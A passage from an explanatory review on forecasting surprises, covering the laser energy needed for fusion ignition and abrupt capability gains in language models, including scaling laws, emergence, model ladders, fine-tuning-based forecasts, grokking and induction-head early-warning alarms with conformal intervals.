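Analysts can also widen a forecast's range to allow for mistakes that nobody has thought of. Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, tried this on the laser energy needed for ignition, using two methods from cosmology. Both are hierarchical, meaning they combine the available estimates while also estimating how unreliable those estimates are.

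The first, which William Press published in 1996, treats each estimate as either right or wrong. A wrong estimate contains no information, so in Hatfield's version the forecast falls back on the prior. With one estimate of the required energy E, the result is a mixture:

$$p(E\mid\text{data}) = w\,p_{\text{right}}(E) + (1-w)\,p_{\text{prior}}(E)$$

Here w is the probability that the estimate is right, given the data and the field's past record. The second method, which Bernal and Peacock published in 2018, assumes that every estimate may be somewhat off. It shifts each one by an unknown amount, rescales its stated error, and infers the typical size of the shifts from how much the estimates disagree.

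Hatfield says estimates at the time were roughly 5 to 10 megajoules. He used 10 ± 1 megajoules as an illustration and says it did not come from a real analysis. His prior gave equal probability to equal ratios between 2 megajoules, about the energy of NIF, and 100 megajoules, and none outside that range. For Press's method, he counted two wrong predictions about earlier lasers and one right one. For the other method, he used the gap between the 10 ± 1 megajoule figure and a pre-NIF estimate of 1 ± 0.5 megajoules.

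| Method | 90% range for the energy needed |
|---|---|
| Prior alone | 2.4 to 82 MJ |
| Ordinary Bayesian analysis | 9 to 12 MJ |
| Press | 7 to 33 MJ |
| Bernal and Peacock | 4 to 73 MJ |

In December 2022, a little over four months after the date on Hatfield's paper, NIF achieved ignition with 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, below every range in the table. Hatfield's definition of ignition matches NIF's fairly well. He defines it as getting more energy out than goes in, and he measures the input as laser energy, as NIF does. He was estimating how big a laser would have to be, which might imply reliable ignition rather than a single success, but NIF has since ignited several more targets at about the same energy.

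The range from Press's method implies about a one-in-six chance that the estimate was wrong. Only 0.6% of the prior lies between 2 and 2.05 megajoules, so under the method, the chance of ignition at 2.05 megajoules or less was about 0.1%. In October 2023, NIF broke even with 1.9 megajoules, an energy the prior had ruled out.

Much of the failure therefore came from the prior. The energy needed for ignition depends on the target, and designers reduced it by improving their targets. The prior's lower limit had seemed reasonable because NIF had fired at close to 2 megajoules for years without igniting. Hatfield mentioned that an unidentified manufacturing problem might be preventing ignition below 2 megajoules, but considered this unlikely. He also noted that surprises in fusion had usually raised the estimated energy, whereas this one lowered it.

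One miss with an illustrative input is weak evidence against the methods, which are meant for combining several independent estimates. Hatfield also tested them on simulated sets of four estimates, after replacing one in each set with a random value. Press's method came close to the truth 90% of the time, compared with 41% for Bernal and Peacock's and 40% for ordinary Bayesian analysis. The test favoured Press's method because the errors were exactly the kind it assumes. For ignition, Hatfield suggests using different codes to make separate extrapolations from NIF and another laser, Omega. A large disagreement between them would be a useful warning.

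### What a passed test justifies

When a simulator passes a test, its users can claim a stated accuracy for one quantity in the tested conditions. If a rival model made a different prediction, the result also changes the odds between the two models. Testing a formula within the simulator can support predictions about quite different systems, if the formula is used over the same range in those systems. For example, drops from a 60-metre tower can support a prediction about a fall of a kilometre.

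Near a threshold, passing a validation test mostly justifies a modest next step. In the feedback example, given the three measurements up to x = 0.3, the chance that the threshold lies below 0.5 is less than 0.1%, so the informative test at 0.5 is also fairly safe. This figure holds only if the equation is right. If a new process could begin before the next test point, experimenters should take shorter steps.

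## Can sudden gains in AI capability be predicted from smaller models?

AI developers also approach untested conditions in steps, training small language models first and then extrapolating to a model that can cost a hundred times as much. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, which is zero when p = 1.

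Average loss falls smoothly as developers spend more training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The usual formula, called a scaling law, is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and compute is about 6ND. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to trained models. With α = 0.25, for example, a model with ten times as many parameters has an A/N^α term 44% smaller, whatever the starting size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, attributes much of this decade's investment in AI to faith in these laws.

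Loss doesn't directly show what a model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) argued that some abilities appear abruptly. On certain tasks, models below some size do no better than chance, while larger ones do much better. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that dangerous abilities, such as writing malicious software, might also appear abruptly, leaving policymakers little time to prepare.

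### Can the scoring create the jump?

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, its chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token, if p is the same for every token | Chance that all ten are right |
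|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

On a test with 100 questions, the model in the first row would most likely score zero. Raising its accuracy per token from 0.5 to 0.8 would add only 11 percentage points to its score, but the smaller improvement from 0.8 to 0.99 would add another 79. Someone who looked only at the last column would see a sudden gain, although the model had been improving all along. People chose this threshold on a smooth scale, as they did with breakeven in fusion.

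When an answer has more parts that must all be right, the sudden gain appears in larger models. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) show that if the error rate falls as a power α of scale, requiring k correct parts instead of one multiplies the scale needed for a given score by about k^(1/α). With α = 0.5, a ten-part answer needs about a hundred times the scale of a one-part answer. They also tested a panel of current language models on a task with several parts. The all-or-nothing score stayed near zero until a single model succeeded, while a score that gave partial credit rose smoothly.

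The all-or-nothing score can still be the one that matters. A program with one wrong token may not run at all, and Snell and colleagues note that many practical and policy questions depend on such scores. The jump can therefore still matter despite Schaeffer's argument, but the argument suggests that forecasters should look for finer measurements in small models.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

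A smoother score doesn't remove every jump. Snell and colleagues scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer on two common benchmarks, and the models still improved abruptly. The benchmarks were MMLU, which has four-option exam questions on many subjects, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning. Snell and colleagues cite similar findings by Du and colleagues (2024).

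These jumps correlate more closely with loss than with model size. Snell and colleagues tested versions (checkpoints) of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters saved at many points in training. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. Their scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to a certain value, then rose. A larger model seems to gain the ability sooner mainly because it reaches that loss sooner.

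Chance also affects a model's capabilities, but developers usually train only one model at each size, so they can't see how much repeats would differ. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. The training examples used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers.

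At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters: models that failed and models that mostly succeeded. The share of successful runs rose fairly gradually with size, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure, the model's largest loss on any token of the answer. The two clusters remained, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them.

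There was also a real minimum size. Models with one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. When Zhao and colleagues added layers, some runs suddenly succeeded at three layers, well below the depth at which most runs did. A developer who trained one model at each size could easily have missed this threshold and reported a larger one.

To see how much chance can matter, suppose that a training run's probability of success rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five successive model sizes, and that a developer trains one model at each size.

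| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Chance that the first success comes at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 32% |
| 4 | 70% | 22% |
| 5 | 90% | 9% |

Even a forecaster who knew the second column exactly couldn't confidently predict where the first success would come. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting both the chance of success and the performance of a successful run. In their counting task, the average score sometimes fell as models grew because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

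The evidence from real language models is weaker, because training dozens of them from scratch would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took existing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomised the last layers, and trained them further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the 80 versions of the smaller model split into one cluster scoring near 0% and another scoring at or above 25%, the level of guessing. All 80 versions of the larger model scored around 25% or higher. The clusters differed mainly in whether the models had learned to reply with a valid option. This shows that a model can learn or miss an answer format by chance, but not that the same is true of a complex ability such as planning. Partly randomised models may also vary more than models trained normally.

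### Climbing a ladder of small models

One way to forecast a model's test score is to predict its loss and then convert that loss into accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a "ladder" of 16 models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four lengths of training for each size. They used these models to predict the scores of two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

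They began by fitting the scaling law to a "task loss", the model's loss on the text of the correct answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

For MMLU, their fitted curve gives an accuracy of about 36% at a task loss of 1.0 and about 52% at 0.75. To forecast a large model's performance, they use the scaling law to predict its task loss from its planned N and D, then read the accuracy off this curve.

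The two large models used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run on the ladder. The average error over eight benchmarks was about 4 percentage points for each model. On four benchmarks, including MMLU, the error was about 2 points or less. The largest error was on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where the forecast was about 51% and the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 62%. Bhagia and colleagues also used the ladder to predict the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model, which took about 600 times the compute of the largest ladder run, and the errors were larger.

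These forecasts are probably best treated as hindcasts, because Bhagia and colleagues compared several versions of the method by how well each matched the large models' scores. For example, replacing task loss with the ordinary loss on web text reduced the error on ARC-Challenge from 10.4 points to 0.9 for the smaller of the two models, but raised the error on HellaSwag from 1.2 to 3.7. Someone forecasting an unfinished model would have to choose a version without seeing these results. Bhagia and colleagues offer some help with that choice, finding that benchmarks on which a small model's loss fluctuated most near the end of training tended to be harder to forecast.

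The method also depended on the answer format. In the main experiments, Bhagia and colleagues compared the model's loss on the text of each possible answer and counted the answer with the lowest loss as its choice. Small models do better than chance on many tests in this format. When the model must answer the same questions by giving the letter of an option, small models score at chance. The two large models also started at chance, then improved rapidly partway through training.

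Based on the reported training steps and batch sizes, that improvement came after about 1.2 × 10²² operations in the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.3 × 10²² in the other, both roughly six times the compute of the largest ladder run. The similarity may be a coincidence, since there are only two models. The ladder runs stopped short of the jump, and their lettered answers gave no usable sign of it. Bhagia and colleagues forecast the final lettered MMLU scores to within 0.4 points, but only by fitting the curve to the large models' own results from after the jump. Getting those results took about a quarter of the training in one case and half in the other.

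### Counting rare successes

Small models may succeed too rarely for an ordinary test to detect. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore generated answers to each question until one or two were correct, up to about 100,000 attempts. They estimated the chance of success as correct answers divided by attempts. Stopping after one or two successes makes the estimate for a single question very rough, but averaging over many questions helps.

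Their extrapolation follows from the scaling law. If one sequence of tokens is by far the most likely correct answer, the probability of producing it is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each of those probabilities is e raised to minus the loss on that token. Hu and colleagues assume that these losses all shrink towards zero at the same rate α as the number of parameters N grows. The chance of success P is then

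$$P = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln(-\ln P) = \ln c - \alpha \ln N$$

so plotting ln(−ln P) against ln N gives a straight line that anyone can extend. For example, suppose that cN^(−α) is 10 for a small model and α is 0.5. The small model succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts, and an ordinary test would record zero. A model with ten times as many parameters succeeds 4% of the time, and one with a hundred times as many succeeds 37% of the time.

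Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different text. They used the models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the performance of a model with 2.4 billion. They made one forecast from average scores and another by extrapolating each question separately, using losses to help with the hardest questions.

| Test of the 2.4-billion-parameter model | Actual score | Forecast from averages | Forecast question by question |
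|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing code), series 1 | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

In the abstract, Hu and colleagues highlight the best of these results, an error of 0.05% of the actual score. The question-by-question errors in the other rows were about 3%, 2% and 19%. They write that they predicted the coding score before training started, which would make it a frozen forecast, but readers can't verify the date. It is also unclear whether they committed to one of the two methods in advance.

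The main weakness is that the experiments covered little of the jump. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so going from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters took only about 2.6 times as much compute. Even the larger model failed at least 94% of the time on every test. The results support the claim that rare successes grow predictably, but they don't show that the same line continues through the steep part of the curve.

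The method has limits on other tests too. With four-option questions, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time and hides small improvements. Eight other tasks required models to follow unusual patterns in a few examples. In five, success grew faster than the formula allows, which Hu and colleagues call "accelerated emergence". They fitted curves to this growth afterwards but did not try to predict it. In the other three, the smallest models succeeded too rarely to provide all the data points.

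Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain two or more ways of solving a task, and that an ability appears suddenly when a better one takes over as the model grows. A common alternative explanation is that the task needs several steps of reasoning, all of which must succeed. They prove that, under their formula, needing several steps makes performance grow more slowly instead, because the step that improves most slowly eventually limits performance on the whole task.

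An example with invented numbers shows why this would mislead a forecaster. Let N be model size relative to the largest model tested so far. One way of solving the task succeeds with probability e^(−6N^(−0.1)), and another with probability e^(−12N^(−0.5)).

| Relative size N | Success by the first way | Success by the second way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05% | about 0 |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
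| 100 | 2.3% | 30% |

Up to N = 1, nearly all successes come from the first way of succeeding, and its curve fits them almost perfectly. Extending that curve to N = 100 gives 2.3%, while the true rate would be at least 30%. More attempts at each question would measure the first way more precisely without revealing the second. A simulator has the same problem when it leaves out a process that hardly matters in the tests. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the explanation is superficial, since a formula that includes both ways fits the curves better partly because it has more adjustable constants.

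### Using scores from models that already exist

Training a ladder of models is too expensive for most researchers. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed "observational scaling laws", which use the published benchmark scores of existing models instead. According to Kearns, the method compresses each model's scores into a few numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. It then fits a curve that predicts the score on a new task from those numbers.

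This lets researchers pool models that different developers trained on different data. But for a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster also has to estimate the few summary numbers, presumably from the planned compute, so the method can fail in that estimate or in the prediction made from it.

Kearns criticises the method because its first combination of scores largely reflects the number of parameters, since larger models do better on almost everything. The analysis also treats errors in the benchmarks as real differences in ability. Using a public leaderboard, Kearns tested an alternative in which size influences ability and each score includes some measurement error. It predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than the observational scaling law did. That comparison was a hindcast because it used existing scores, and it tested predictions for new benchmarks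 rather than for more capable models.

Another approach is to predict abilities from proxy tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes efforts to find simpler tasks on which small models' scores correlate strongly with abilities that appear later. Confirming such a correlation requires some models that already have the ability, so for an ability that no model has yet, forecasters must assume that a correlation found for other abilities also holds for this one.

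### Moving the jump to smaller models

Snell and colleagues tackled a harder problem, predicting a jump from models that still perform at chance. They found that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones. By measuring this shift with different amounts of data, they could estimate how capable a model would need to be for the jump to occur with almost no fine-tuning data.

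They describe a model's score as a flat line followed by a rising one:

$$\text{score} = B + A\,\max(L^* - L,\,0)$$

Here L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, and L* is the loss at which the ability appears. B is the score at chance, and A is how fast the score rises afterwards. They assume that L* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples F as

$$L^*(F) = k(\log F)^{a} + C$$

The researchers fine-tune each checkpoint from one training run on several subsets of the data, often including some with only a few hundred examples, and fit both formulas together. They then set F to the very small number of examples normally included in a question's prompt. The resulting L* is the forecast for models without fine-tuning.

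Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true L*. To see how early they could have made a successful forecast, they removed the most advanced checkpoints and fitted the formulas again.

| Benchmark | How much more compute the first model with the ability needed |
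|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure is less reliable than it seems, because one of the forecasts made with more data narrowly failed. All four results are hindcasts on released models, made when the researchers already knew that a jump had occurred. The method also assumes that a jump exists, much as the Atlantic forecast used an equation that always contained a threshold.

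The tolerance of 0.1 is also rather generous. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues forecast a jump at a loss 0.15 below that of LLaMA 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching that loss would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as many. At that rate, an error of 0.1 corresponds to nearly a threefold error in size, almost as large as the compute leads in the table. The conversion differs between families of models, and their errors were well below 0.1 when they used all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. Still, a forecast that barely passed the test might have been of little use for deciding how large to make the next model.

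The LLaMA 2 experiment used APPS, a difficult set of programming problems, of which the model with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16%. Fine-tuned versions did better, and Snell and colleagues used their results to forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They made this forecast before any outcome was known, but testing it would require someone to train a larger model on the same data. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for abilities that combine many skills, such as those of AI agents, which are among the abilities policymakers most want to anticipate.

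### The GPT-4 forecast and the limits of reach

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4. It reports in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it predicted the model's success on HumanEval coding problems from far smaller models and recorded the prediction before training ended. Snell and colleagues say that OpenAI predicted across a 1,000-fold increase in compute. Hu and colleagues give a factor of more than 10,000, which seems to refer to OpenAI's separate forecast of the loss. OpenAI has not disclosed enough of its method for others to repeat the forecast. It also acknowledged that some abilities remained unpredictable, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

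OpenAI's report also includes a task on which larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have forecast a further decline, and fitting those results more closely would have made the wrong forecast look more certain. Such a reversal can happen without a sudden change in loss.

OpenAI's coding forecast extrapolated much further than those by Snell and colleagues, but it was also easier to make. Smaller models could already solve some of the coding problems, so OpenAI had a trend to extend.

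| Published test | Furthest extrapolation in compute | Performance of the models used for the fit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, coding | about 1,000 times | already solving some problems |
| Bhagia and colleagues, answer text | about 600 times | already above chance on many tests |
| Snell and colleagues, MMLU | 4.3 times | at chance until fine-tuned |
| Hu and colleagues, coding | about 2.6 times | rare successes, found by repeated attempts |

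Hu and colleagues didn't try to forecast further ahead, so their figure isn't an upper limit for the method. But in these tests, nobody forecast a jump at more than about four times the compute of models that showed no sign of the ability in ordinary use. Developers can easily increase compute by more than that between two models.

### How often are the curves regular?

Testing a few well-chosen benchmarks can make forecasting look easier than it is. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly, as the standard formula predicts. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

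The 61% includes all five irregular patterns, only one of which was a sudden rise. Lourie and colleagues also required a close fit to a fairly simple curve. They class a steep S-shaped curve as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, while Bhagia and colleagues use such a curve in their method and left out two benchmarks because the results were noisy. The two studies are therefore compatible, but a forecaster can't assume that a new task will behave like the successful examples.

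The shape of a curve can also depend on how researchers set up the test. Ten of the 46 tasks also appeared in another project, where three of them showed a different pattern. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but improved smoothly in the other, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in one project, apparently because the models' losses were too close together to reveal one.

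The text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text by their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. One collection appeared better when the models had equal loss on web text, but the other appeared better when they had equal loss on computer code. Loss predicts ability less well when a developer changes the training data between models.

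Some of the failures may come from careless small-scale experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They couldn't recover a usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but the law was visible with 64 and accurate with 256.

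Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries four combinations has a 28% chance of finding such a setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The smaller models will therefore tend to perform worse than they could, so the fitted curve will fall too steeply and probably overestimate how well a much larger model will perform. Adding more models tuned this poorly would make the developer more confident in the curve without correcting the error.

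Lourie and colleagues found that, even with better tuning, small errors in the fit grow when they extrapolate the loss, so they recommend relying more on qualitative conclusions, such as which of two designs benefits more from size. They also tested loss rather than sudden gains on tasks, and they connect the two using earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their losses are equal. If that holds, a good loss forecast can show that a planned model will match an existing model's abilities. But if the planned model will reach a lower loss than any existing model, there is no model to compare it with, so the forecast doesn't show which abilities it will gain.

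## Can the moment a capability appears in training be forecast?

Abilities can also appear suddenly within a single training run. The model's size is then fixed, and the forecaster tries to predict from the training so far when the ability will appear. Researchers have mostly studied this with two examples that take little enough compute to repeat many times, grokking and induction heads.

Grokking is when a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to answer new questions correctly. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. The network trained on half of the possible sums and learned them almost perfectly within 300 steps, but took about 7,000 steps to do as well on the other half.

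In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues attribute the delay before a network generalises to competition between two circuits, or groups of connections that each do a particular job. The network learns the memorising circuit faster, but the generalising circuit gives more confident answers for parameters of the same overall size. Training usually penalises large parameters, so it gradually favours the generalising circuit. The researchers also showed that a network can later lose the ability to generalise.

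An induction head is a component of a language model that copies repeated patterns. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, the head attends to the token after the first A and makes the model more likely to predict B. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends to the token just before the current one. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022 did not use the earlier A B at first, then formed induction heads between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. This two-head circuit normally needs two layers, but one was enough when Olsson's team built the previous-token step into the model.

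### Warning signs without dates

Notsawo and colleagues noticed that training loss tends to oscillate early on in networks that later grok. They trained networks with many combinations of settings and mapped the strength of the oscillations over the first 400 steps. This map resembles a map of the networks' accuracy after 10,000 steps, so the signal might help researchers stop runs that are unlikely to grok. But it predicts only whether a network will grok, not when, and the evidence is the resemblance between the maps rather than a count of correct predictions and false alarms.

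*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. On a task that translates commands into actions, this quantity rose sharply before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked, and gave no warning in the other. But the warning didn't indicate how soon grokking would follow. In three runs with the same settings on a task with nested parentheses, it came at step 200 each time, while the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

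Xu also fits a curve relating the lead time to the grokking time, and for the commands task the fit is almost perfect (R² = 0.99). A close fit is expected when the alarm comes very early, because the lead time is the grokking time minus the alarm time, so the two are nearly equal. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), which uses the same signal on arithmetic, reports that early in training the signal looks similar in networks that will grok and networks that won't.

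In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) forecast when a network will grok (generalise after a delay). They estimate the remaining training time from how evenly the network's internal activity spreads over its available dimensions. They report an average error of 4.1%, which is hard to reconcile with their 95% range of plus or minus 6,000 steps, about half of the average lead time of 12,370 steps. The measure also collapsed in some simpler networks that never grokked, so relying on it alone would produce false alarms.

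*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) withdraws an earlier version's claim that another signal predicts grokking. Memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and on average by a wider margin than the signal did. But memorisation was useless for predicting when a particular network would grok, because all the networks on a given task memorised at the same checkpoint. The signal was little better. The rank correlation between its timing and the grokking time was 0.18, where 1 means that the two put the runs in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

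For induction heads, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use only settings that developers choose before training. If each update uses B sequences of C tokens, the heads begin to form after about

$$N = 574{,}000 \times B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives 46 million tokens, or about 2,800 updates. Model size made no significant difference. The predicted and observed values have a correlation of 0.986, but this is a hindcast. The equation also gives the same date for every run with the same settings.

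Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived spectral warning signals for four kinds of transition. Howe (2026) says in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that they reported no lead time, false-alarm rate or comparison with a simpler method. Howe set out to provide all three for induction heads.

### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

Howe trained 30 two-layer language models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. All 30 learned to copy, so they varied only in when they learned it. In the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, some seeds never succeeded. Howe counted a model as able to copy once repetition improved its predictions by 2 units of loss in two consecutive checks, which means multiplying the probability of the right token by about 7.4. The models reached this threshold between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

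The alarm goes off when a previous-token head forms in the first layer, defined as the head's score reaching 0.10 on a scale where 1 would mean attending only to the previous token. Models whose alarms went off earlier also tended to learn to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995). The alarm preceded copying by a median of 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point.

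For comparison, Howe also tested an alarm based on the training loss, using the alarm level that worked best in hindsight. It achieved the same rank correlation as the previous-token alarm, but it was detecting the change as it happened, with a median lead of only 50 steps and a worst case of 25 steps late. Before the experiment, Howe had registered rank correlation alone as the measure of success, and by that measure the previous-token alarm failed to beat the loss. Howe reports this failure and now gives the correlation and the lead together.

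The alarm also has to do better than a simple forecast based only on the other runs. That forecast could have put the capability's appearance anywhere between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a range of 1,750 steps, which the alarm narrows to 300.

### From an alarm to an interval

Howe obtained the 300-step range with a conformal interval, which uses a forecaster's past errors to decide how wide the next forecast should be. Take n earlier runs, calculate the size of the forecast error in each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, the interval is

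$$\hat t \pm e_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where t̂ is the new forecast, here the alarm time plus 975 steps, and e₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest error. The brackets mean rounding up.

Howe used 15 runs and aimed for 90% coverage, so k is 14.4 rounded up to 15, and the interval's half-width is the largest of the 15 errors. If the new run is like the old ones, each of the 16 runs is equally likely to have the largest error, so the new run falls outside the interval at most one time in 16, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The method fails if the new run comes from different conditions, because the old errors may then be too small.

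The intervals covered all 15 remaining runs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since Howe acknowledges that these seeds were not blind, and 975 ± 150 steps matches the leads reported for the whole set of 30. Three later tests are better evidence because Howe fixed the rule before training any of the models.

| Test | What changed | Forecast | Runs inside the interval | Coverage shown with 95% confidence |
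|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining seeds | Nothing | Alarm + 825 to 1,125 steps | 15 of 15 | At least 82% |
| First frozen test | Wider model, less repetition | Same | 10 of 10 | At least 74% |
| Second frozen test | A new artificial language | Same | 9 of 10 | At least 61% |
| Third frozen test | A new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 | At least 55% |

The last column applies the formula for successes in a row, adjusted for the one miss. The first two frozen tests together (19 of 20) show coverage of at least 78%, which is good for frozen forecasts but can't distinguish 90% coverage from 80%.

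### Runs built so that the ability cannot form

Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the ability never appears. Ordinary failures are ambiguous, because a network that hasn't learned something by the end of training might have learned it with more time. Howe therefore built blocked runs, in which the ability cannot form. Ten models trained on the same language without any repetition, so copying never helped them. Five others had only one layer, which is too few to form the circuit.

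The alarm did not go off in any of the 15. Howe reports having wrongly predicted that it would go off in the ten without repetition. The test was an easy one for the alarm to pass, because the next token in that language depends only on the current one, so a model gains nothing by attending to the previous token unless the text repeats itself.

Howe then designed a "trap" language in which the next token also depends on the previous one. In this language, a model benefits from a previous-token head even if it never learns to copy. The simple alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. Howe had predicted this failure.

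The fix was to require both the previous-token head and some early improvement in copying at the same check. Neither sign was reliable alone, since the second also gave temporary false alarms in two of the ten runs that did learn to copy. The combined test gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of either language. In the trap language, it also put the ten successful runs in the correct order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

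Howe calls the false-alarm rate "certified" because the appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. That result rules out only rates above about 9%. For the trap language, which had ten runs, the limit is 26%. A different kind of trap could also defeat the combined alarm, and Howe has tested only one kind.

### When the training conditions change

Howe also tested why the 975-step lead had held in the first two frozen tests. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, multiplied the gap between alarm and ability by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. At the lower learning rate, a typical gap would be about 2,200 steps, so the original interval would have ended about 1,100 steps too early. The first two frozen tests had changed the model and the language, neither of which much affected the speed of learning.

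Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time the ability took to appear. The median was 84.3%, with a range from 73.9% to 89.8%. This suggests a forecast of

$$t_{\text{ability}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

The limits of 1.11 and 1.36 in the third frozen test are essentially the extremes of those 80 runs, and they make the forecast much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, the original rule gives an interval of 300 steps, but the ratio gives one from about 6,100 to 7,500, nearly as wide as the spread among the original 30 runs. The actual ratios in the third test lay between 1.16 and 1.23, so a narrower interval would have worked there too, but five runs at one new learning rate are not enough to justify using a narrower interval elsewhere. No one knows why the fraction should be about 84%.

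Changes in conditions hurt forecasts more in Howe's experiments on grokking, which used 466 runs on arithmetic and handwritten digit recognition. One alarm tracked the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of a network's parameters. This was a reasonable choice because *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, in experiments that held the norm at different values, the delay before grokking grew exponentially with the value. But when Howe tested the alarm on runs in which experimenters had controlled the norm, its median lead fell to zero.

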